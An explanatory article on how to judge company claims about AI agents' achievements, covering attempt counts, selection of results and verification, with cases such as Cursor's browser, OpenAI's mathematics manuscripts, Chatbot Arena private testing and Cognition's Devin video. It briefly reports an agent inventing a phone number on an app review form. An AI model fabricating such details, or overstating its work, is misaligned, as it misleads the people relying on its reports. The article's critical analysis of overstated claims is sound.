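# How to read company announcements of what AI agents have achieved

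## What an announcement of an agent's achievement claims

An AI agent is a program that runs an AI model in a loop, usually a large language model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The model receives a goal, chooses a step, carries it out with a tool such as a web browser or a command line, reads the result and chooses the next step, until it reaches the goal or something stops it. Companies that build agents regularly announce achievements such as producing a proof that resolves an open mathematical problem, discovering security flaws in widely used software, completing a program or making a scientific finding.

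Some of these announcements report major results. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture nearly 170 years old, which he had found with Claude. Other results seem less impressive once outsiders examine the details, as happened in January 2026 after Cursor, a maker of programming software, announced that its agents had built a web browser. The two kinds look much alike in a short announcement, so to tell them apart, readers need to know what information a complete claim would contain.

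### Agents, harnesses, runs and attempts

An agent combines a model with a harness, the software that supplies prompts, tools, memory and tests, and sets the rules for starting, stopping and combining runs. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. Two companies can therefore get quite different results from the same model.

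A run is one execution of an agent from its starting prompt to its end, and its trace is the log of everything the agent did. An attempt is one try at one task, whether the agent succeeds, fails or gives up. A run is often a single attempt, but a long run can contain attempts at a hundred tasks, and a company can start the same task afresh in fifty runs. The number of attempts matters because an agent may complete a task in one run and fail at it in the next. Anthropic separates the agent's closing message from the outcome. If an agent reports that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

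### The full form of a claim

With these terms, a claim that a reader can interpret has roughly this form:

> System S achieved result R on task T in k of n attempts, with help H and at cost C. Verifier V confirmed the result, others achieve baseline B on the same task, and the company published the result under selection rule G.

S means the model and the harness. The number n is the total from which the successes came. H covers what people prepared beforehand and their interventions, meaning anything a person does during a run that changes what the agent does next. The verifier is the person, program or experiment that decides whether a result counts as correct. A baseline is the performance of people, older tools or cheaper models under stated conditions. A selection rule determines which results the company publishes.

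It is quite possible to report most of this. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) describe having an agent build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in a harness called OpenClaw, made one full attempt after two rehearsals that stopped short of submission. People stepped in five times, four times because Apple's rules or a software crash forced them to and once because the agent lost track of login details it already had. The attempt cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on building and submitting the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had replied. Apple's reviewers approved the app, though its sound switch did nothing and the agent had invented a phone number for the review form. These details give readers a fairly good understanding of what happened, including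 how little Apple's approval guarantees about quality.

This kind of reporting is common but inconsistent, even in research papers. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) covers 24 systems that carry out research. The developers of 88% of the systems stated where people entered the process, those of 67% gave the number of attempts and the selection policy, and those of 38% explained how they checked that a result was new.

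A press-ready sentence holds far less. Take an invented one: "Our agent found twelve flaws in a week without human help."

| Part | What the sentence gives | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| System S | "our agent" | Which model and harness, and whether outsiders can use them |
| Result R | "twelve flaws" | How serious they are, and whether an attacker could use them |
| Task T | nothing | Which software, with what access, and with which defences switched on |
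| k of n | k = 12 | How many programs the agent searched, and how many false alarms came with the twelve |
| Help H | "without human help" | Who chose the targets, wrote the prompts and sorted the reports |
| Cost C | "in a week" | How many copies of the agent ran at once, and the bill |
| Verifier V | nothing | Whether the software's maintainers confirmed the flaws |
| Baseline B | nothing | What an older scanner or a human expert finds in the same code |
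| Selection rule G | nothing | Whether this was the only week or the best of thirty |

### Four kinds of claim

Not every blank matters equally. It depends on what the company is claiming.

An existence claim says that an agent did something at least once. If the verifier is sound, one success is enough to establish the claim, whatever n was, because failed attempts don't make a valid proof less valid. The relevant parts are R and V, and also H if the company says the agent worked alone. Sceptics sometimes undervalue existence claims. Kapoor and colleagues argue that what an agent can do only under favourable conditions today may soon become widespread, so a single demonstration gives institutions time to prepare.

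A rate claim is about how often an agent succeeds on a defined set of tasks, so a single success is weak evidence for it. If an agent succeeds once in a thousand tries on average, a company that runs it 3,000 times has about a 95% chance of at least one success. The company's announcement of that success could be identical to one about an agent that never fails. To judge a rate, the reader needs n, a clear definition of T, and G, because publishing only the successes leads readers to overestimate the rate.

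The invented sentence is strictly an existence claim. But readers can easily take "twelve flaws in a week" to mean that the agent finds twelve flaws every week, and that human researchers would presumably have taken longer.

A comparison claim is valid only if its baseline comes from the same task, with similar help and a similar budget. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic used Claude agents to write a C compiler, a program that turns C source code into instructions a computer can run. It cost about $20,000 and could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Kapoor and colleagues recount that enthusiasts saw months of expert engineering done in days, while critics compared the compiler with what a competent compiler engineer would produce. Both views had merit, but they relied on different baselines, and readers have to choose their own when an announcement doesn't state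 one.

A trend claim says that agents are improving over time. It needs at least two dated measurements in which the task, the help and the budget stayed the same. Goldman (2026) placed Cursor's browser in such a trend in the Fortune article *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, writing that early models stayed on task for seconds, later ones for minutes and then hours, and now a system had kept going for a week. Both the models and the harnesses had improved, but Lin, the Cursor engineer who ran the project, wrote in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the prompts mattered more than either. He also found OpenAI's GPT-5.2 much better at long unattended work than other models, so the model accounts for some of the improvement, but the length of one run cannot show how much.

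### The layers of an announcement

A single result usually appears in several places. An executive posts a sentence or two on social media. The company publishes a longer account on its blog, sometimes with footnotes on the test conditions. It may also publish a technical report, often called a system card when it covers a new model, and sometimes it releases code, data or traces.

Cursor's browser went through most of these layers within ten days. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, posted that the browser "kind of works" and that the agents had run for a week without human intervention. The post drew more than six million views, according to Goldman. In the company's blog post, Lin reported over a million lines of code in 1,000 files and stressed how hard it is to build a browser from scratch, but he did not state that this one worked. An outside programmer, the pseudonymous embedding-shapes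 (2026), then reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that trying to compile the code produced 34 errors, and could not find a version among the latest hundred that compiled cleanly.

The browser did work. Within days Cursor added build instructions. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026), an independent software researcher, reports that he followed them and got a working window that displayed Google's home page and his own blog, legibly but with obvious glitches. He then interviewed Lin, and *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) gives conditions that the shorter versions had left out. JavaScript, the language behind most interactive web pages, was switched off. The agents had used outside libraries for page layout and other parts of the work, which doesn't fit well with the description "from scratch". Lin had never meant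 the browser for real use; he wanted to study how large numbers of agents could work together.

The claim of autonomy held up better. Once a run had started, people could stop it but not steer it, although Lin had experimented extensively with the prompts beforehand. "A week" was a poor measure of the effort, because about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak. A full week at that level would be about 38 years of agent time.

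Outside developers were unenthusiastic about the result. One of them, Medhurst, said in The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale* that it was impressive for working at all but "definitely not a good browser engine". Willison (2026) soon provided a baseline, reporting that one engineer with one agent had produced a solid basic renderer in three days and 20,000 lines. So the existence claim was true, but the implied comparison, that such a job needs a swarm of agents, was weak.

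Wording tends to weaken from the first layer to the last. An executive has room for two sentences and writes for customers and investors, and the conditions on a result are cut first because they take the most words. Engineers write for other engineers, who will notice an overstatement. Once the code is public, anyone can run it to check the claims. Still, the evidence for this pattern is individual cases, and the browser fits it only partly, because Truell's "kind of works" was modest. Fortune dropped that modesty in its headline, "with no human help".

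### Commercial motives and the case against dismissal

An announcement can move share prices. On 23 February 2026 Anthropic published a blog post about using Claude Code, its programming agent, to modernise software written in COBOL, an old language that still runs on many IBM mainframes. According to heise online's *AI to help modernize COBOL systems*, the post's central promise was that this work would now take quarters instead of years. Reuters (2026) reported that IBM's shares fell 13.2% that day, their steepest daily drop in more than 25 years. A company whose blog posts have this effect has a strong reason to write them with investors in mind, within whatever legal duties apply to it.

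*Against Credulous AI Hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a strong version of this argument, that model releases and their documentation are advertising and readers should treat them with significant scepticism. Its main example is Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos could turn a flaw in the Firefox browser into a working attack 72% of the time, against 1% for the earlier Opus 4.6. By the essayist's account, the test used an imitation of Firefox without critical defences, and nearly all the successes relied on two flaws that Firefox's developers had already fixed. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, the rate of full success fell to 4.4%. That is a large change in T, which the headline number concealed. But the essayist gives no matching figure for Opus 4.6, so readers can't tell from the 4.4% how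 much of the improvement was real.

Several commenters thought the essayist's scepticism was one-sided. The essayist had cited an "independent" analysis in which small, cheap models found many of the same flaws as Mythos. One commenter objected that the analysis came from AISLE, a company that sells a rival bug-finding system. The commenter added that AISLE had given the models selected pieces of code and reported no false-alarm rate. The same commenter doubted that hype explains why Anthropic publishes long documents admitting errors that outsiders could hardly have found. Another argued that inventing unpublished flaws would be a strange marketing ploy, since the company would soon be found out.

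AISLE's founder later joined the thread, declared his interest, and reported that his system had found six flaws that Mythos had missed in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. This evidence is useful, but it comes from a company with something to sell. A defender of AISLE in the thread quoted the internet company Cloudflare, which had run several models through the same harness. Other models found a fair number of the same bugs, but Mythos went further and chained minor ones into a serious attack. By then even this critic of the hype accepted that Mythos was much better at writing attacks, so the advance was real but narrower than the 72% suggested.

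The Riemann proof shows what readers can lose by distrusting every announcement. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician, announced it on 20 November 2026, after six weeks of work with a non-public version of Claude. The News International's *Anthropic's stock market debut overshadowed by AI's claim to solve maths mystery* (2026) noted that the announcement came just after the company's stock market debut. In Caixin's *证明黎曼猜想，是一场踩中IPO节点的意外吗* (2026), the columnist Guo Ruidong asked whether that timing was an accident and called mathematical proofs the most cost-effective publicity material available to technology giants.

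Alpöge had written the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians announced the next day that several proof-checkers had confirmed it. Three days later, Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Slumps Below IPO Price*, still called the breakthrough "supposed". The shares had by then fallen below their offer price, so the proof had done little to prop up the stock. A commercial motive may explain why a company announces a result in a particular week, or which results it announces at all, but it has no bearing on whether a proof-checker accepts 17 million lines of Lean. The existence claim is settled, but the proof doesn't show how many other open problems Claude had tried and failed to solve.

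## How many attempts were made

Ten proved theorems could come from an agent that nearly always succeeds or one that nearly always fails, so readers need to know how many problems it attempted. That total is missing for the Riemann proof, because there is no count of the problems Claude tried and failed to solve before it.

### What to count

"Attempts" can mean several quantities. Suppose a company gives its agents 100 problems and has them try each one five times, which makes 500 attempts. Each run covers ten problems and uses four agents, so there are 50 runs and 200 agents. The agents submit 40 answers for checking, and the checker accepts 20, each for a different problem. The company could truthfully report success on 20% of problems, 4% of attempts or 50% of submitted answers, or it could report only the 20 solutions.

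The most useful figure depends on the reader. Someone who can afford only one attempt at a problem needs the success rate per attempt, while a volunteer who maintains a program and has to read the agent's bug reports needs the rate per output. The numbers of runs and agents mostly affect the cost. In an earlier project, OpenAI ran 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The denominator for that project is one if measured in problems, or about a century if measured in agent time, assuming all the agents ran throughout.

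### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

> 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a probability of success p = 0.001 and there are n = 4,000 attempts, the chance that they all fail is 0.999^4000, or about 2%, so the chance of at least one success is about 98%. The expected number of successes is only four, though, and the chance of more than ten is about 0.3%. If the reader knows n, a large number of successes is therefore evidence that they didn't come merely from making many attempts.

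The formula works best for attempts at many different problems. Repeated attempts at one problem are rarely independent, because whatever made the agent fail the first time tends to make it fail again, so extra attempts usually help less than the formula predicts.

Researchers use two standard measures for repeated attempts at a task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For an agent that succeeds in 60% of independent attempts, pass@5 is 1 − 0.4^5, or 99%, and pass^5 is 0.6^5, or about 8%. A company could report either number for the same agent. Pass@k is fair when a quick, reliable check can pick out a correct answer, as with a formal proof. For an agent that issues refunds, pass^k is more relevant, because every failure affects a customer.

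An average success rate isn't enough to work out either measure, as two invented agents show:

| | One attempt | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A succeeds half the time on every task | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Agent B always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A reader needs results from several attempts at each task to tell agent A, which is worth running again, from agent B, for which another run would waste money.

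Small samples add another difficulty. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems of First Proof, a challenge set by research mathematicians, and published its attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Ten is a good denominator because other people had set it in advance. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, OpenAI thought after expert feedback that at least five of the attempts were likely correct. It had earlier been confident about another that turned out to be wrong.

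Five out of ten is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 81%. If the model's true rate on such problems were 19%, it would get five or more right in about one of every forty sets of ten problems, and a true rate of 81% would produce five or fewer equally often. With 50 successes out of 100, the interval would be 40% to 60%. Changing the verdict on one of the ten problems would also move the rate by ten percentage points. The interval accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that these ten problems were unusually easy or hard for a model.

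If an agent has completed n tasks without a failure, the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with that record is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and it comes from finding the failure rate f that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − f)^n = 0.05 gives f ≈ 3/n when n is fairly large. Thirty flawless tasks are compatible with a failure rate of 10%, and it takes about 300 to lower the limit to 1%. The rule also works for zero successes. If a model has failed in all 50 attempts at a problem, its chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 6%.

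### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of ten results from an internal model. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many problems it had spent money on without solving. A month later theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the mathematicians' social network Mathstodon, passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500, which would be a success rate of 2%. The rumour is weak evidence, but readers had little other information about the number of attempts.

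OpenAI disclosed more the next time. On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, sorted into 372 groups, and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). 372 out of 4,000 is 9.3%, or about one problem in eleven. With this many problems, chance would shift that rate by less than one percentage point either way. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand success rate would have produced about four results, so persistence alone can't explain this release.

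It matters much more what the two numbers count. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) relays OpenAI's description of the 372 as results that "either resolve or make substantial progress on" open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, break this down: by OpenAI's account the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. Several rates are therefore possible:

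| What counts as a success | Number | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A manuscript | 722 | 18% |
| A problem solved or advanced | 372 | 9.3% |
| A problem fully solved | about 234 | 5.9% |

The 18% figure is a mistake because it divides manuscripts by problems, and the release has nearly two manuscripts for each problem. The other two figures are defensible, though even the 9.3% assumes that each of the 372 groups corresponds to exactly one of the problems OpenAI started with. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) calls the groups "result families", which may not match the original problems one to one.

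An overall rate also averages over problems of very different difficulty. Leech and colleagues count 90 apparent proofs among the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, on a list ranked by AI models. If OpenAI tried all 500, the model succeeded on 18% of them, and if it tried fewer, the rate was higher. The rate on the remaining 3,500 or so would be about 8%. It is odd for a model to do better on the more important problems. Perhaps importance is a poor guide to difficulty, or perhaps OpenAI put more effort into the famous ones. A breakdown of the 4,000 by field, age and effort would help settle this, and would be far more useful to a mathematician than the average.

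*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent; Slashdot reports "almost all". Either way, the statement describes only the runs that worked. It rules out a person guiding the agent during those runs, but it doesn't rule out OpenAI giving the same prompt to several fresh agents and keeping the best answer. A 9.3% success rate per problem could mean one attempt at each with a 9.3% chance of success, or four independent attempts at each with a chance of about 2.4% per attempt. That difference is large for someone who plans to try the model once on their own problem.

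At least one result, among the most celebrated, was an exception to the standard procedure. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said that this partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis would have earned a human an instant Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's documentation sets it apart from the usual method, and they infer that it needed far more computing. A reader who combines "one prompt" with "Fields Medal" would be mixing facts about different results.

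The cost per result also depends on how many problems were attempted. OpenAI estimates that each result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro on average, which Leech and colleagues convert, very roughly, to between $100 and $1,000. If failed problems used as much computing as successful ones, OpenAI spent nearly eleven times as much per result, or between about $1,000 and $11,000. That may still be cheap for an open problem.

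Leech and colleagues reported on 10 October that 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, or about 156 if the share refers to the 372 problems. They also give a figure of 45%, which is the success rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement and is unrelated to Lean. The drop from 45% to 9.3% would mean the model got worse only if the two sets of problems were equally hard.

A count of errors also has to be compared with the number of results checked. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The company revised fourteen more the same day and made further fixes later in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).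 The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the 722 manuscripts, but a reader can't work out the collection's error rate without knowing how many manuscripts had been checked carefully. After one day, that was probably a small fraction. The three withdrawals also weren't independent failures, since manuscripts in the release build on one another, so one mistake can invalidate several of them and one successful check can support several.

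### Whether failures matter once a proof is correct

One could object that the number of attempts doesn't matter in mathematics. About 3,600 failures elsewhere don't make a theorem false, and journals don't ask mathematicians how many problems they gave up on before solving the one they submit.

This is right for an existence claim. In *About FrontierMath* (2026), the research group Epoch AI describes earlier AI results as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. It argues that several questions remain, including how significant the results are, and it has built a collection of open problems in tiers of significance to help answer them. A mathematician who wants to use a theorem can ignore the number of attempts, but one who wants to know whether to hand a problem to the model, or what that would cost, can't. The comparison with human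 mathematicians also has limits, because mathematicians who publish a paper aren't usually inviting readers to hire them for the next problem.

The objection also assumes that the proof is known to be correct. If reviewers can miss errors, the number of failures affects how much a reader should trust each success. Suppose a model tries 4,000 problems, and 2% of its failures are wrong proofs that get past the reviewers. If it solves 2,000 problems, the company publishes 2,000 correct proofs and 40 wrong ones, so about 2% of the published proofs are wrong. If it solves only 200, the company publishes 200 correct proofs and 76 wrong ones, so about 28% are wrong. The reviewers are equally careful in both cases, but in the second the model has more failures that could get past them.

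These numbers are invented, and nobody yet knows the real ones for OpenAI's release. The low success rate is little reason to doubt the results that have a complete Lean proof, because a wrong proof is very unlikely to pass Lean's check. OpenAI warns that the other results may contain errors, so for those the low success rate is a good reason to wait for expert review before building on them.

### OpenAI's research tasks

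Some announcements report success rates, which count failed attempts as well as successes. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), on how coding agents are speeding up its research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. In October, working without human intervention, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Between 1 August and 18 October, the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

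OpenAI's researchers chose the tasks during their daily work by deciding what to hand to an agent. The denominator therefore includes only delegated tasks, not those that staff kept for themselves, perhaps because they expected an agent to fail. Headlines tend to omit that the tasks were delegated. The word "delegated" is missing from the headlines of both Udinmwen's report for TechRadar (2026) and The Rundown AI's article, though the latter uses it in the first paragraph. The summary of Udinmwen's article also turns the 25% into a claim that agents "fail 75%" of complex inference coding tasks. But the 25% covers only success without human help, so the other 75% can include tasks that an agent finished after somebody stepped in.

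*Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The view inside OpenAI" and published by OpenAI in September, found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one intervention. At that time, OpenAI measured success with an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorted the tasks by outcome. The human time for each task was an estimate. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and its chart of success rates over time omitted any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

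Leaving out uncertain cases can change a success rate considerably. If 100 tasks include 30 clear successes, 35 clear failures and 35 that the classifier can't decide, the reported rate is 30 out of 65, or 46%. The true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%, depending on how the undecided tasks turned out. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the September rules may not all apply to the 46% in that comparison. It still helps to look for the share of uncertain cases and how often the classifier agrees with the researcher who set the task.

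The rise since March is harder to interpret than the October level because the tasks changed too. Suppose the agents never improve, and succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks. If staff delegate one monitoring task for every four coding tasks, the overall success rate is 36%. If staff later learn what agents are good at and delegate three monitoring tasks for every two coding tasks, the rate rises to 57%. That is a gain of about 22 percentage points with no improvement in the agents, nearly as large as the gain OpenAI reported for two-to-four-hour tasks.

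People who trust their agents more may also give them harder work, which would lower the success rate and hide some of the improvement. OpenAI's September report found its own researchers delegating higher-level and longer tasks over time. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share of individual users requesting at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours had grown nearly tenfold since the start of the year. Sorting tasks into time bands removes some of this effect, but two three-hour tasks can still differ greatly in difficulty.

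OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents. The agents probably did improve, since the rate doubled in one band and nearly tripled in the other while models were getting better generally. But readers can't work out from the published rates how much of the rise came from better agents and how much from better delegation.

The usual way to avoid this problem is to keep the tasks fixed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) used the same 170 tasks for every model and based their difficulty on how long human professionals take. Its confidence intervals come from repeatedly resampling the families of tasks, the individual tasks and the attempts at each one, so they reflect luck in both the choice of tasks and the attempts. But a fixed set may not resemble the work people want done. A company with OpenAI's records could combine the two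 approaches by giving its October agents a sample of the tasks its staff had delegated in March.

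## How the announced results were chosen

A reader who knows that an agent made 500 attempts still needs to know how the company chose which results to publish. It might publish every run, a random tenth of them, or only the ones that look good in a video. Most companies select to some extent because few people would watch 500 runs. Showing a good run isn't dishonest, but readers who assume it is typical will be misled.

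### Five kinds of selection

The most familiar kind of selection is choosing the best example. For example, a company might run its agent fifty times on one task and show the cleanest run. The run is real, but a customer who tries the same task should expect a worse result.

A company can also choose easy tasks before any run starts. Outsiders find this harder to spot because there may be no failures to hide. If an agent completes 50 out of 50 easy tasks, the company can report every run and still show a perfect record. The choice needn't be deliberate. OpenAI's success rates came from tasks its researchers had delegated, presumably just to get their work done.

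Choosing the measure afterwards means looking at several scores and reporting the flattering ones. According to Chan's 2024 essay *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, OpenAI gave its model GPT-4o a score of 88.7% on a widely used multiple-choice test, using a prompt that made the model reason in steps, and compared this with rivals' scores obtained without such a prompt. Under the rivals' conditions, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. OpenAI also reported only six of the ten standard tests that Anthropic had used for its competing model, and Chan wonders whether GPT-4o did worse on the other four. If two models are equally good, each will lead on about half of any ten tests, so either company could publish a table of only the tests its model won.

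Changing a measure is less worrying when the change is public, because readers can see when and why it was made. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, keeps a public *Leaderboard Changelog*. Its entry for 12 October 2026 describes a new way of scoring how agents handle failed commands. Arena changed the rules because the old ones had sometimes counted correct tests and empty searches as failures.

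Stopping a test early when the results look good is harder to spot than deleting failures, because the published count still includes every task the agent attempted. Suppose an agent succeeds at half of all tasks, and its maker plans a test of 20. The chance of 14 or more successes, a rate of at least 70%, is about 6%. If the company also checks the results after ten tasks, and stops there if the agent has at least seven successes, its chance of reporting at least 70% rises to about 19%.

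Finally, a company can leave entire failed projects unpublished. Even someone who reads everything the company publishes then gets too favourable a picture. Medicine has the same problem, called publication bias, which is one reason researchers register trials before they know the results.

### What a selected success is worth

Readers can use Bayes' rule to work out how much selection weakens the evidence. Suppose an agent is either reliable, succeeding in half its attempts, or unreliable, succeeding in 1% of them. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the agent is reliable, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the agent is unreliable. Readers multiply their earlier odds that the agent is reliable by this ratio to get the new odds.

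If the company made one attempt and it succeeded, the ratio is 0.5 / 0.01, or 50 to 1. A reader who started with even odds should now be 98% confident that the agent is reliable.

Now suppose the company made 500 attempts and announced a success. The reader learns only that at least one attempt succeeded. This is practically certain for the reliable agent and has a probability of 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%, for the unreliable one. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.007 to 1, so the reader's confidence that the agent is reliable rises from 50% to 50.2%.

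| Attempts behind one announced success | Likelihood ratio for "reliable" | Confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 98% |
| 10 | 10.4 | 91% |
| 100 | 1.6 | 61% |
| 500 | 1.007 | 50.2% |

The reader loses information because the company publishes only one of the 500 outcomes, not because it made so many attempts. If it published all 500, the reader would see either about 250 successes or about five, and would know which agent it was.

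Readers usually don't know how many attempts there were. Suppose they think one attempt and 500 attempts are equally likely. The chance of an announcement is then 75% for the reliable agent and 50% for the unreliable one, so an announcement favors the reliable agent by only 1.5 to 1. Even a moderate suspicion of selection removes most of an announcement's value as evidence, so a credible statement that this was the first and only attempt is very useful.

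None of this weakens an existence claim, which one verified success settles in every row of the table.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of choosing the best result involves chatbots. Chatbot Arena is a website where people type a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores for a leaderboard that the AI industry and the press follow closely.

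In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined data on two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. To look for unannounced models, they also collected about 5,800 comparisons between January and March 2025 and traced the anonymous models to their makers. They found 27 private variants from Meta in March alone, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google over the three months. Companies could test many variants, see the scores and publish only the one they liked. According to the abstract of the paper's conference version, the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second on the leaderboard.

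In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, the best of 20 variants scored about 50 points higher than a single submission. They also tested this on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard and is now called Arena, disputed much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected to a claimed boost of more than 100 points, which LMArena said came from an arbitrary assumption in the simulation. The body of the revised paper gives a lower figure of 50 points, although one summary box still gives 100 points for ten variants. LMArena's own simulation produced a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and this shrank towards zero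 as new votes came in. LMArena also pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap between them was ordinary noise.

That last point is correct, but a company that submits several copies and keeps the highest score exploits this noise. If the published ranges are 95% intervals, the scores of identical copies vary with a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the highest score among 27 copies would average roughly 20 points above their true score. More votes reduce the variation, which explains why LMArena's figure is lower.

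LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, makes the stronger objection that the simulation mixed real improvement with luck. A company that tests 27 different variants may find one that is truly better, and helping it do so is part of what a leaderboard is for. Readers benefit only from the real improvement. Fresh votes after release can separate improvement from luck, because a lucky score will tend to fall.

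Still, readers benefit only if the company releases the model that earned the score. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 model on its leaderboard was a version customised to please human voters. LMArena then added the publicly available version separately.

Both sides had an interest in the dispute. Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked at Cohere or its research lab, and Cohere enters its own models on the leaderboard. The authors disclosed this. The paper called the private testing an undisclosed privilege for a few companies. LMArena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could use it, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. According to The Decoder, LMArena also called the practice "a positive thing" if it helps companies build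 models that people prefer.

Singh and colleagues wanted the leaderboard to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a company could test at once, for example to three. The operators adopted neither idea. Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows companies to test several variants anonymously, withdraw them and receive the scores privately. A later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules.

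Other rules did change. A model that the company tested privately now carries a "preliminary" score until enough people have voted on it after its release. A company that wants a score listed before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Once a public model's test has begun, nobody can stop it, so a company can't end the test while its model is ahead. These changes deal fairly well with lucky scores and substituted models, but readers still can't see how many variants a company rejected. Testing models before release is common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 tests of unreleased models, alongside over 400 public ones.

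### The Devin video

The video that the start-up Cognition published in March 2024 is an early example of selection in an agent demonstration. Wu (2024) wrote in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* that the company had tried giving its agent, Devin, real jobs on the freelancing site Upwork "and it could do those too!" In the video, Devin writes and debugs code to run a computer vision model and compiles a report on the results.

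Carl Brown, a software engineer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, checked the video against the original job. 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* summarises what he and others found. The client had asked for detailed instructions for running some existing models on a rented Amazon server. Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence of the advertisement, which omitted this request, and told it to "figure it out". One of the bugs Devin fixed was in a file it had written itself. The work took Devin many hours, while Brown did what the client had asked for in about 30 minutes.

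Another critic saw "road damage" in the site's search box and concluded that Cognition had looked for a job that suited Devin. That is plausible, though 80 Level's reporter said that companies often choose their examples for promotional videos. Changing the task was the more serious problem, because a reader can allow for a favourable choice of job but not for success at a different job from the one advertised.

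Tangermann, in *The "First AI Software Engineer" Is Bungling the Vast Majority of Tasks*, quotes Brown calling Devin's work "kind of impressive". But the company had said viewers could watch Devin get paid for doing work, and Brown called that a lie. Neither 80 Level's article, from a month after the launch, nor Tangermann's, from early 2025, includes a reply from Cognition to the criticism.

The same announcement also contained much better evidence. Wu reported that Devin had resolved 13.86% of the problems it faced in SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real faults in open-source software, against 1.96% for the best earlier system. Devin therefore failed at about six problems out of seven. Cognition disclosed that it had tested Devin on a random quarter of the benchmark. A random sample can be unrepresentative by chance, but nobody has picked the tasks to flatter the agent.

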